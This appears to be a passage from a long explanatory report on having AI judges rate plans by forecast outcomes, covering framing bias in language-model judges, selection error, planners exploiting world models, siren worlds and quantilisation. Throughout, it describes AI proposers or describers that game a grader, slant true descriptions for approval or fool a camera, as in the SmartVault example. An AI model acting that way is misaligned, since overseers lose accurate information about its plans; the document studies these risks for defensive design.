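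The Center also suggested small experiments, including one in which a model forecasts the readings of two sensors in a simulated grid crossed by moving patterns called gliders. In training, whenever the sensors fire 200 steps apart, one glider has passed both. The method being tested must then recognise a new case in which two separate gliders happened to arrive with the same timing. The Center expected ordinary training to solve such examples, because a human simulator would have no particular advantage in them. It wanted to know whether anomaly detection could solve them too.

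Work on anomaly detection has slowed. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center describes it as "mostly on the back burner" and reports that nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The researcher still considers the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good to be a real technical problem, and says they have done little work on what an AI should be aligned to.

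In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reorganised its research around a narrower goal, set out in *Competing with sampling* (2025). It wants to estimate a neural network's behaviour from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, more efficiently than by running examples. Developers normally run a network on many inputs and assume that it behaves similarly on the others, so a network that behaves badly only in rare circumstances could pass every test. The method in the Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* passes an approximate probability distribution through the network layer by layer, without running the network on any particular input. It clearly beat random sampling on wide networks of a simple type, but those networks had random weights, so they had not learned anything that a judge might need to know.

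Christiano returned to the Center in 2026 as its executive director. In *returning to arc*, he estimated that the Center had about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every network's behaviour has an explanation, but he sees less than even odds that finding it won't be much harder than training the network. He still expects explanations to help developers reward an AI based on why its results look good, which was the original ELK idea, but the Center has not spent much time on that recently. A good explanation of a predictor would be very useful in the SmartVault, but nobody can yet produce one for such a model.

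### When an independent check is enough

The problem is much milder when someone can check the outcome in a way the plan doesn't affect. The river town can compare its gauge with one upstream that another authority runs, or ask residents whether their cellars are wet. In the shopping experiment, the simulator worked from product data that the chatbot couldn't change, so a false claim about a TV didn't alter the TV's record.

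Checks don't have to cover every plan if the same system proposes many of them. Suppose the developers train the SmartVault on ratings of its footage, but sometimes send a trustworthy person to look at the diamond and use the result in place of the rating. If they check a fraction q of cases, locking the door still averages 0.90, while the swap averages 0.99 × (1 − q), so locking the door scores higher once q exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If the best honest plan protected the diamond only half the time, they would have to check about half the cases. Harder tasks need more checking because faking success gains more over an honest attempt.

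The risk also depends on what the proposer can do. FOREWARN's control program could only choose among ways of handling a few household objects, so it had little opportunity to tamper with the camera. A search over every action a building's controls allow is more worrying, as is an AI that can edit the records a later check would use.

Some outcomes also take too long to check. If the river town relocates a neighbourhood, it may take twenty years to learn whether the residents' lives improved, and by then the families can't move back. Random checks can improve a proposer that makes thousands of small decisions, but they come too late for a single irreversible plan.

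## Does the way a forecast is presented sway the judge?

The wording of a forecast can change the judge's verdict even when the forecast is accurate and hides nothing important. The classic experiments on framing varied how they described outcomes to people, not how they described plans, so replacing a plan with its predicted outcomes doesn't remove framing effects by itself.

### The disease problem

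In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes (*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, 1981). One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and would otherwise save nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read that 400 people would die for certain under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and otherwise all 600 would. The programmes were the same, but only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

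Prospect theory, which the same two psychologists developed, attributes the difference to what people compare an outcome with. "200 saved" leads people to compare the outcome with everyone dying, so it feels like a gain, and people tend to avoid risk when they think about gains. "400 die" leads them to compare it with everyone living, so it feels like a loss, and people tend to gamble to avoid losses.

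*CogBias* (2026), which studies similar biases in language models, reports that reviews pooling many experiments confirm a moderate framing effect and that a 1982 study by McNeil and colleagues documented it in medical decisions.

The outcome score avoids part of the problem because the judge rates one future at a time and doesn't weigh a sure option against a gamble. If the judge gives 100 to a future in which all 600 people live and 0 to one in which they all die, the gamble scores 33 under any wording. But the judge might still give the certain outcome 45 when it reads "200 people are saved" and 20 when it reads "400 people die". The certain option would then beat the gamble only under the first wording, as it did in 1981.

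### How strongly wording affects language models

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tests language models on four choices like the disease problem, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each choice has a gain version and a loss version. In some runs, the models could first read up to two, three or four of seven cards with details such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording. In the 1981 experiment, the gap was 50 points.

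| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

More information made most of the models less sensitive to wording, but GPT-4o-mini was more sensitive with four cards than with none. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble. A model may have switched to the safe option because of those details while remaining just as sensitive to wording. Much of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak worded as deaths. Those models may have been responding to a famous problem in their training data.

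Models trained to reason through mathematical problems seem less swayed by wording. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models and 360 people on choices between gambles. The reasoning models were largely insensitive to whether outcomes were worded as gains or losses, while the conversational models were considerably more sensitive than the people were.

This suggests using a reasoning model as the judge, but its advantage may not extend beyond gambles with stated payoffs. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* asked seven models whether someone should go ahead with a risky treatment, investment or legal claim. Restating a chance of success as the matching chance of failure changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues had found insensitive, changed its recommendation in 32.6%. A model can calculate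 the expected payoff of a gamble for money, but advising someone on whether to sue requires a judgment about how much each outcome matters. Rating a town's possible futures is more like advising on a lawsuit.

Only 0.63% of answer pairs changed from "yes" to "no". Most changes were from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, or from "yes" to "uncertain". Shifts like these might not affect a pipeline that only ranks plans, if they applied equally to every plan. They would matter more for a veto, because the same forecast could pass or fail depending on its wording.

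Direct tests of language models as judges have mostly used written answers instead of forecasts. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, describe the effect of framing on such judges as largely unexplored. Related tests show that judges respond to several features of presentation:

- Across twelve tests of bias in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median 2026 language-model judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain.
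- In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people preferred the version of an answer with headings, bullets and similar formatting 57% of the time. Four of the five language-model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.
- In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), GPT-5.5 chose between answers with equivalent content, one of which displayed what looked like citations. It picked that answer 85.8% of the time, while Claude and DeepSeek models picked it about half the time.

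Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to judging plans in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*. They rewrote 600 research ideas in different styles, for example with more confidence or a grander vision, and had language models score them. Style changes altered 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top thirty.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) reports a more reassuring result: ten reasoning models were broadly trustworthy as judges on average. But a more detailed prompt could make a judge much less lenient, by 28.9 percentage points in one comparison. A judge that is reliable on average may therefore still be wrong about the one decision a town has to make.

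### Choices that every description makes

A person or model writing up a forecast has to choose which facts to include, what to compare the outcome with, how far ahead to look, and how to express the probabilities. In the flood example, each choice could favour either the levee or relocation even if every statement were true.

| Choice | A description that favours the levee | A description that favours relocation |
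|---|---|---|
| Which facts | Many residents may refuse to leave | The old streets become a riverside park |
| Which baseline | Compared with today, 400 households lose their homes | Compared with doing nothing, 400 households escape repeated floods |
| Which horizon | The river has a 0.1 chance of overtopping the levee in ten years | The river has a 0.4 chance of overtopping the levee in fifty years |
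| Averages or cases | In 4 of 10 forecasts, the town pays for two half-empty districts | One family spends its first dry winter in a new house |
| Numbers or words | The residents have a 0.6 chance of resettling well | The residents will probably resettle well |

The riverside park was part of the proposer's original pitch. If it appears in the forecast and the describer emphasises it, the judge reads much the same pitch, but from a source that seems neutral.

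A describer that reports only the likeliest outcome for each plan has the same effect as a predictor that returns only one future. Relocation wins 80 to 70 instead of losing 64 to 56, even though the predictor worked correctly and both descriptions are true.

Vague words can also sway the judge. One card in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment used "likely" for a chance of 50% to 90%, which covers both the 0.9 chance that the levee holds and the 0.6 chance that residents resettle well. A judge who sees "likely" for both plans and takes it to mean 0.75 will score the levee at 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 10 = 55 and relocation at 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65.

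Ge and colleagues gave models either the odds of a gamble or a list of 20 or 100 past results. The lists moved every model's choices away from those that maximise the expected payoff, much more for conversational models than for reasoning models. They moved people's choices toward those that maximise it, so a format that helps a human judge may not help a model that stands in for one. Some of the difference may come from chance, since a list of 20 results from a gamble with a 70% chance of winning can easily contain 15 wins.

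An earlier verdict can also serve as the baseline. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seven of eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included information about a previous evaluation. If the town revises a plan and asks for a new verdict, the judge probably shouldn't see the old verdict.

### Rewarding the describer for the verdict

A describer can slant a forecast by accident, but training can make the slant systematic. Suppose a model writes the descriptions, and its developers reward it when the judge approves of the plan. Its reward is then J(render(o)), the judge's score for its own text. The proposer was rewarded the same way in the ordinary arrangement, with J(text(p)), so the describer will also learn to use whatever wording raises the score. It can do this without inventing anything, because it has plenty of true statements to choose from, like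 those in the table above.

Developers might do this without meaning to, by training the whole pipeline on whether users accept its recommendations or by trying several describers and keeping the one whose reports users like best.

Flattering descriptions can change a decision even if they raise every plan's score equally. If the describer's wording adds 10 points to both plans, the levee rises from 64 to 74 and relocation from 56 to 66. The ranking is the same, but relocation now passes a veto that rejects any plan below 60. The increase is also unlikely to be equal, because some plans have more attractive details to emphasise.

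Language models can slant factual writing when they have a goal. *JANUS* (2026), a paper on this distortion, found a positive framing effect in text by both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The effect remained when a different model scored the framing.

### JANUS, a guard that learns which forecasts are useful

An unrelated system with the same name shows that a reward based on the judge doesn't have to be a reward for approval. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained a guard that monitors an AI agent and tries to stop it before it does harm. The guard reads what has happened so far and writes a short forecast of what will follow. The same model then acts as judge, using the forecast to label the situation safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. The reward for a forecast combines two measures:

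reward = (1 − λ) × fidelity + λ × usefulness

Fidelity is how closely the forecast matches a summary of what happened next in a simulated run. Usefulness is mainly how often the judge gives the correct label after reading the forecast. GPT-5.5 supplied the correct labels for the training data, and λ sets the balance between fidelity and usefulness. A forecast that makes a dangerous action look harmless lowers the reward because it leads the judge to the wrong label.

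Xiong and colleagues tested the guard with different values of λ. The table shows how many harmless tasks the agent completed on one test, and how many attacks succeeded on average across three tests.

| Weight on usefulness (λ) | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.25 | 56.7% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 68.0% | 7.2% |
| 0.75 | 46.4% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 39.2% | 12.9% |

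The balanced reward, with λ at 0.5, was the best compromise. With λ at 0.75, the guard stopped more attacks but seems to have blocked many harmless tasks as well, possibly because its forecasts became too alarming. Suppose a plain forecast has a fidelity of 0.9 and a usefulness of 0.7, while an exaggerated one has 0.6 and 0.95. With λ at 0.5, the plain forecast earns a higher reward, 0.80 compared with 0.775. With λ at 0.75, the exaggerated one earns more, about 0.86 compared with 0.75. The results measure the guard's decisions, not the truth of its forecasts, so they can't confirm this explanation.

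When λ is 1, the model isn't rewarded for making true forecasts. The same model writes and reads the forecasts, so it could in principle learn wording that signals a label without describing any real future.

The forecasts helped the judge. When Xiong and colleagues removed them at the point of use, the average attack success rate rose from 7.2% to 12.3%. The rate was 5.2% when they gave the judge a summary of the true future.

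JANUS avoids rewarding persuasion because it has a correct label for every training example, but no such label exists for a decision like whether a town should relocate a neighbourhood. If a designer used the judge's approval instead, the usefulness term would reward persuasion, and only the fidelity term would counteract that.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a fixed questionnaire. The describer answers the same questions about every plan, in the same order and units, and lists every outcome with its probability. This prevents it from using "likely" for one plan and "0.6" for another.

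The best evidence for stating the chance of success and the chance of failure together comes from *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. Models' recommendations differed between gain and loss wording in 34.2% of cases. Stating both chances cut this to 6.7%, about as often as the models disagreed with themselves when they read identical wording twice (7.1%). Telling the models to work out both chances and ignore the framing only cut it to 22.8%. Changing the description seems to work better than warning the judge about the framing. Ji and colleagues similarly found that asking judges to consider the influence of style did not reliably help.

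The result of a questionnaire still depends on which questions it includes. If it asks how many households will lose their homes but not how many will flood, the levee will win every time. The judge's instructions can also change the result. In one experiment in *Structured but Fragile* (2026), language models evaluated plans for defending a computer network. When the instructions asked about effectiveness, budget and coverage instead of risk reduction, ChatGPT gave one strategy a very high score, while the other judges' results stayed much the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), even rewording the instructions while keeping their meaning changed which answer the judge usually preferred in 5 of 20 cases.

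A designer can also show the judge several versions of the same forecast and compare the verdicts. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) recommends this for measuring what a model values, because the answer to a single question may reflect the wording as well as the model's values. If the judge prefers the levee to relocation in every version, the town can be more confident in the result. If the ranking changes, a person should look at the forecasts directly.

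Averaging the versions is less satisfactory. The average of 72% and 22% in the disease problem is 47%, but we have no reason to think 47% of people would choose the certain option after thinking it over. Two versions may also differ in meaning more than the designer intended. For example, "200 people are saved" doesn't strictly specify what happens to the other 400.

A judge can also pass a consistency check if its scores don't respond to any differences between forecasts. In one of Ji and colleagues' tests, a model specialised in reviewing research papers hardly reacted to style, but it also never scored a stronger idea above a weaker one. A useful check therefore needs some pairs of forecasts whose outcomes differ, to test whether the judge can tell them apart.

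Training can make judges more consistent. *DeFrame* (2026) found that existing methods for reducing social bias in language models often left differences between framings, while a method aimed at consistency across framings reduced them. Ji and colleagues trained a small model to identify an idea's style and pass it to the judge. Judges who received this information preferred a strong, plainly written idea to a weak, hyped one 89.9% of the time, up from 55.4%, though style alone still changed their scores almost as much as before.

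The remaining remedy is to reward the describer independently of the verdict. Developers can train it to match accurate descriptions, as Wu and colleagues did for their robot system, and not tell it which plan the user prefers. This removes the incentive to persuade, but it may make the descriptions less helpful. In JANUS, a reward for fidelity alone produced a worse guard than the balanced reward, perhaps because a summary can resemble the true future overall and still miss the detail that matters for safety.

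A designer could test the describer without using the judge's verdict. A separate model would read only the description and try to reconstruct the forecast, including its probabilities, and the designer would compare the result with the original. A description that mentioned only the successful relocation would fail, because the model couldn't recover the 0.4 chance that many residents stay. But "200 people are saved" and "400 people die" would both pass if the model was told that 600 lives were at risk, so the designer would still need to try both versions on the judge.

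## What happens when the best-scoring plan is picked from very many?

The plan with the highest score is usually worse than its score suggests, and the gap widens as the number of plans grows. This happens even if nobody tries to deceive the judge and the scores are right on average. Some plans score highly because they are good and others because the judge happened to overrate them, and the top of a long list contains many of both.

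Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this selection error in business decisions. They showed that someone who takes value estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect that option to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. An EA Forum entry, *Optimizer's curse*, quotes their simplest example. Three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 too high.

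### A thousand flood plans

Suppose the river town's proposer writes 1,000 plans. Their true values follow a standard normal distribution, so their average is 0 and about two-thirds fall between −1 and 1. A plan's score is its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with variance s².

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.241. The scores are more spread out than the true values, with a variance of 1 + s², so the top score averages 3.241 × √(1 + s²). On average, only a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of a plan's score reflects its true value, and the rest is error. Multiplying the two gives

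expected true value of the chosen plan = 3.241 / √(1 + s²)

If the judge reads the proposal texts and the error variance is 2.25, the winning plan scores 5.84 on average, but its true value averages only 3.241/√3.25 = 1.80. The selection error, the difference between the two, is about 4.

Now suppose the town uses the pipeline instead. The predictor's errors have variance 0.64, and the rendering and the judge add 0.25 each. The errors are independent, so their variances add up to 1.14. On average, the winning plan scores 4.74 and is worth 3.241/√2.14 = 2.22.

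These variances are invented, but the condition for the pipeline to help is general, as long as the errors are independent and normal:

predictor variance + rendering variance + judge variance < variance of judging the text

Removing the proposal text therefore isn't enough, because the pipeline also adds error. If the predictor's error variance were 4, which is plausible given how badly current models forecast the effects of unfamiliar changes, the total error variance would be 4.5. The chosen plan would then be worth only 1.38, less than if the judge had read the proposal text.

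The table shows how the results change with the number of plans.

| Number of plans | Judging the text: top score, true value | Pipeline: top score, true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02, 0.31 | 0.83, 0.39 |
| 100 | 4.52, 1.39 | 3.67, 1.71 |
| 1,000 | 5.84, 1.80 | 4.74, 2.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.77, 2.70 | 7.11, 3.32 |

The town is more disappointed when it picks from a million plans than from two, but it also gets a much better plan. With errors of this kind, searching more plans always helps.

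The town can also correct for the disappointment. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, presents Smith and Winkler's advice to combine a noisy estimate with what one expected beforehand. In this example, that means dividing each score by 1 + s², where s² is the plan's error variance. The ranking stays the same if every plan has the same error variance, but it can change if some forecasts are noisier than others. A plan that scores 5 with an error variance of 4 is worth 5/5 = 1 on average, while a plan that scores 3 with a variance of 0.5 is worth 3/1.5 = 2.

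### Correlated errors and rare large ones

The pipeline's advantage shrinks if its parts make the same mistakes, as they may if the predictor, the describer and the judge are all language models trained on similar text. If the correlation between each pair of errors is ρ, the variance of their total error is 1.14 + 2.1ρ, so the pipeline loses its advantage over judging the text when ρ reaches about 0.53. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the plan the pipeline chooses is worth 1.57, compared with 1.80 for the plan chosen by judging the text.

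Errors that are usually small but occasionally very large are worse, because picking the highest score tends to select the plans with the largest errors in their favour. Suppose one plan in 1,000 triggers a fault in the predictor that adds 10 points to its score. Such plans are otherwise ordinary, so their average true value is 0. The fault raises the error variance only from 1.14 to 1.24, so the condition above still favours the pipeline. But a list of 1,000 plans has a 63% chance of containing at least one of these plans, and if it does, one of them will almost certainly score highest. The chosen plan's true value is then only about 0.9 on average across all such lists, with or without a faulty plan.

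With 100 plans, the chosen plan is worth about 1.55, so searching more plans now makes the result worse. A developer who tested the pipeline on 100 plans would also have about a 90% chance of never encountering the fault.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim for it. As optimisation gets stronger, ordinary selection error tends to appear first, and the form in which something actively works against the measure tends to appear last. This last form is the hardest to notice in advance, partly because a system's own search may not produce such an adversary until the search is powerful enough.

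Judging plans by their written descriptions also produces rare large errors, such as overrating a plan because its description is unusually persuasive. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on which has more errors that a search through many plans can find, and average accuracy doesn't measure that.

### Planners that exploit learned models

For years, researchers have seen searches exploit faults in predictors. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a small control program to dodge monsters' fireballs inside a learned model of the video game Doom. In some runs, the program found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. When the model had little randomness, programs could get a perfect score of 2,100 inside it most of the time but do worse than random play in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber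 attributed this to the program reaching situations unlike those in the model's training data, where the model was wrong.

To counter this, they made the model's predictions more random. *World Models* (2018), another account of the same work, reports that this made the model harder to exploit, and that programs which did well in the more random model generally did better in the normal game.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes the same problem in newer systems. World models usually learn from recordings of experts, but a planner considers any sequence of actions that improves its score, including ones no expert would try. The paper retrains the model on the real outcomes of the planner's proposed actions, which works only for plans that someone can try out.

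The clearest recent measurements come from *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026), which studies planners that control simulated robots and other agents. A planner generates 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that the world model predicts will end closest to the goal, and generates more like them, usually for 30 rounds. The predicted distance from the goal takes the place of a judge's score. No plan comes with a persuasive description, so any failure comes from the search and the model alone.

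In a task that required moving through a door between two rooms, the researchers carried out the plan from each round of the search to see whether it worked. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the world model predicted better and better results. After 30 rounds, the planner failed on 64 of the 122 problems it had solved at some point. At round 10, 85% of the difference between two plans' predicted results carried over to their actual results. By round 20 this had fallen to 44%, so the planner was choosing plans mostly based on the model's errors.

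Scores based on the predictions were little better than chance at separating plans that would fail from plans that would succeed. For all but one of the failing plans in the door task, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real final state would be. A judge looking at these predictions would have seen a normal room with the agent in the right place.

Tian and colleagues traced the fault to the training data. The recorded positions showed the agent moving only half as far as it did in the images, and the planner learned to exploit the difference by making its actions too large. Correcting the data and retraining the model raised the success rate from 39% to 82%.

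Of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner tested, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six lost 8% or less. Planning again after seeing the result also helped. In the door task, a planner that stopped each search after ten rounds and could make a second plan succeeded 88% of the time. Replanning is harder when the first plan is difficult to undo, such as when a town has already relocated a neighbourhood.

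*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. It tested whether planners that follow a model's gradients, the directions in which its predictions improve, exploit the model's errors more than planners that try random variations. All the planners predicted better results than they achieved, by similar amounts (2.05 to 2.19 with the shortest planning horizon). The researchers expected some optimism because of how they had trained the model, and they found no evidence that their main method exploited the model more than random sampling did. The test compared planners but didn't measure whether longer searches made any of them worse.

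### Penalising uncertain forecasts

The usual defence is to lower a plan's score when its forecast is uncertain. A common way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several predictors and measure how much they disagree:

penalised score = average score − k × standard deviation of the predictors' scores

Suppose the search produces a relocation plan whose predicted scores average 90 with a standard deviation of 10, while the levee's average 64 with a standard deviation of 1. If we subtract k standard deviations from each average, the levee wins 61 to 60 with k = 3, but relocation wins 70 to 62 with k = 2. The designer has to choose how heavily to penalize uncertainty, and a large k will also reject good plans just because they are unfamiliar.

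Penalising disagreement among predictors works only if they disagree about the faulty plan, and predictors that learned from the same bad data may not. In Tian and colleagues' door task, penalising disagreement among five predictors raised success from 39% to 61%, but correcting the data raised it further.

A different check worked better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to work out, from two successive predicted states, how much movement it would take to get from one to the other. If this didn't match the planned movement, the plan lost points. This raised success to 76%. The check depends on working backwards from a result to the action that caused it, which is easier for a robot's movements than for a housing policy. It also brought no significant gain in the six combinations where exploitation was a minor problem, and success fell in several of them.

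### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Even with a perfect predictor, the judge can still be wrong. AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrated this with siren worlds, futures that look irresistibly attractive but hide something terrible. He first imagined a malicious superintelligent AI that designs futures for people to inspect. The AI has to describe each future honestly and bring about whichever one they approve, so it can do harm only by choosing which futures to show them.

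Armstrong argued that a whole future contains far more than anyone can inspect. The inspectors' values, questions and habits of following up on first impressions are all much simpler than the future itself, so the AI can design a future that passes every check and hide suffering where nobody will look. It might even make the future seem complicated and slightly frightening at first, so that the inspectors feel they are gaining wisdom as they come to understand it.

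Armstrong then dropped the malicious AI from the scenario. Siren worlds are possible futures whether or not anybody designs them, so a search through every possible future will include them. His inspiration was Christiano's indirect normativity, in which an AI looks for the future that an idealised judge would rate highest.

A marketing world is a future that scores highest because of how good it seems. It need not hide anything evil, but Armstrong expected that seeming as good as possible would usually interfere with being good. People who are really happy don't keep announcing it in case someone is watching. If an observer scores worlds for happiness, a world of puppets that can be made to display any feeling will probably score higher than a world of happy people who are free to do as they like.

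In the flood example, suppose the forecast includes interviews with residents five years after the move. One plan gives families a housing allowance and leaves them free to complain. Another pays the allowance only to families who speak well of the scheme. An accurate predictor will forecast more favorable interviews under the second plan, and the judge will rate it higher unless the rendering mentions the condition. The SmartVault's fake diamond is a similar case, except that the camera can't show that the real diamond is missing, whereas a judge with enough time could have discovered the condition on the allowance.

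As with extra sensors in the SmartVault, adding more checks doesn't necessarily help, because the search will favour futures that pass them all.

### Is the top-scoring world still the best bet?

Several people objected that Armstrong had shown only that the top-scoring world probably isn't the best one. One commenter distinguished what people would truly prefer (A) from the criteria they can apply (B). The world that scores highest on B is unlikely to be the best by A, but that doesn't mean it scores low on A. If B is the best available estimate of A, the commenter argued, then that world is still the best bet, and a random world with a lower score should be worse on average.

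Armstrong replied that pushing B to its maximum takes resources away from A. If A is apples and B is bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. Another commenter suggested that seeming good and being good are correlated among ordinary worlds but may not be among worlds that already seem excellent, because making an excellent world even better is hard, while exploiting a judge's bias may be no harder than it is in ordinary worlds.

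If the errors in the thousand flood plans' scores are independent and normal, the commenter is right, and the highest-scoring plan is always the best bet. The top plan is worse than a random one only if the errors are so strongly biased towards bad plans that the error falls by more than one point for every point by which true value rises. Armstrong's case for searching less hard doesn't require so strong a bias. With the rare fault, a faulty winner is worth 0 on average, the same as a random plan, but a random plan from among those with fairly good scores is worth much more, because few of those plans are faulty. The commenter's claim that a lower-scoring world should be worse on average therefore fails when the very highest scores come mainly from errors.

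Both situations seem to occur in practice. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, long searches did serious damage in seven combinations and little or none in six.

### Searching less hard

The simplest alternative to picking the top plan from very many is to consider fewer plans. Armstrong gave an example in which one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A random search of 10^102 worlds would find about a hundred acceptable ones and almost certainly no siren or marketing worlds. A search of 10^121 would find about ten siren or marketing worlds, and one of them would score highest. Nobody knows the real proportions, so it is hard to know when to stop searching.

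He also suggested limiting the search to realistic choices. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to only about 33 million possible futures, which is probably too few to include a siren world. But he said it was crucial that none of the options involve an AI that is itself trying to pass the inspection.

Satisficing means accepting any plan that is good enough, for example by choosing at random among all plans above a set score. Commenters also proposed taking the first acceptable plan the search finds. Armstrong thought this was better than his own idea of picking the best plan from a limited search.

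Quantilisation replaces the fixed score with a share of the plans. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition, which amounts to the following. The designer chooses a base distribution P, such as the plans that experienced planners would write, and a fraction q. The system then picks at random from the top fraction q of P, ranked by score, with each plan's chance in proportion to its probability under P. If harmful plans have probability r under P, the chance of picking one is at most

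r / q

This holds however badly the judge overrates harmful plans, because even if all of them are in the top fraction, the other plans there make a harmful one less likely to be picked. *Embedded Agency* compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random choice is very likely to be safe, while a search for the most extreme apple might consider only bad ones.

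The table compares the average true value of the plan each method chooses, with and without the fault that adds 10 points to one plan in 1,000. It uses the pipeline's error variance of 1.14.

| Method | No fault | Rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 plans | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Best of 100 plans | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Random choice from plans scoring above 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

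Quantilisation does well here. It loses 0.4 when there is no fault and gains about 0.8 when there is one. Its chance of picking a faulty plan is 0.001/0.01 = 10%, compared with about 63% for picking the best of 1,000. But 10% is high for an irreversible decision, and over twenty separate decisions the chance of picking at least one faulty plan rises to 88%.

The guarantee also depends on the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted one would come from. If developers train the proposer on the pipeline's scores, it will learn to write more plans that trigger the fault. Once more than 1% of its plans do, the top 1% will consist almost entirely of such plans, and picking at random from them won't help. Quantilisation is therefore much safer when the plans come from a source that was never trained on those scores.

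There is also no obvious way to choose q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies the idea to agents whose reward signal may be wrong, leaves open how an agent could set the cut-off itself. One of Armstrong's critics was "kinda horrified" by this whole class of remedies, objecting that they do the wrong thing less effectively instead of finding the right thing to do.

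### Should an AI aim for a good evaluation at all?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objects to AI designs in which one part, the proposer, looks for plans that will get the highest score from another part, the grader. Suppose the goal is to make diamonds, and the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. Turner argues that the proposer's goal is a high estimate, not diamonds. Even if training goes exactly as intended, a plan that fools the grader can serve the proposer's goal as well as a plan that makes diamonds, and better if the grader overestimates it by enough.

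He contrasts this with an AI that values diamonds themselves. It would also predict the results of its plans, but it would want accurate predictions because a mistake would leave it with fewer diamonds. His follow-up, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, argues that such an AI's values don't have to withstand a determined search for errors. The values guide the AI's search for plans instead of being the target of a search, so an AI that can reflect on its own thinking will try to avoid inputs that would mislead it.

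Turner's argument applies to the pipeline if the proposer aims for a high outcome score. The predictor, the rendering and the judge then together act as the grader, and the proposer would benefit from an error in any of them. The argument applies less to a proposer that learned to write plans in some other way and whose plans the pipeline only ranks. Turner doesn't object to all use of evaluations in training. For example, people's ratings of a robot's backflips might teach it to do backflips without teaching it to care about ratings.

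One critic replied that the alternative has the same weakness, because giving the AI its values can also go wrong. If people reward the AI for pictures of diamonds because they mistake them for real ones, it may come to value the pictures, and a capable AI will pursue that goal very effectively. The critic also argued that an imperfect grader is good enough if this particular proposer can't exploit its mistakes.

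Turner's supporters answered that training can fail in either design, but only the grader design leaves the AI with a reason to mislead its overseers when training succeeds. The critic rejected this comparison, arguing that if successful training means the AI gets exactly the right values, then in the grader design it should mean a grader without exploitable errors. The AI would then have nothing to gain by trying to mislead the grader.

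Another reply was that an AI sometimes has to plan with a model of the world, because it may have no existing behaviour to copy and no chance to practise. The river town is in much the same position.

A designer could reward the proposer for the actual outcome, measured later, instead of the predicted one, so that it wouldn't benefit from errors in the forecast. The proposer would still have an incentive to fool the judge, but it would also benefit from accurate forecasts. The developer of a chatbot that recommends televisions could measure the outcome after a few weeks, but measuring the outcomes of the flood plans would take far too long.

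## What does the judge lose by not reading the plan?

Many people care how a result comes about, and a judge who sees only results can't take that into account. Suppose the river town has two ways to relocate its riverside households. One plan offers each household a fair price and answers its questions. The other has officials falsely tell residents that insurers will stop covering their street next year. Under both plans, the forecast for five years later is that 400 households live on higher ground and no lie has been discovered. If the judge rates that future 80, both plans score 80.

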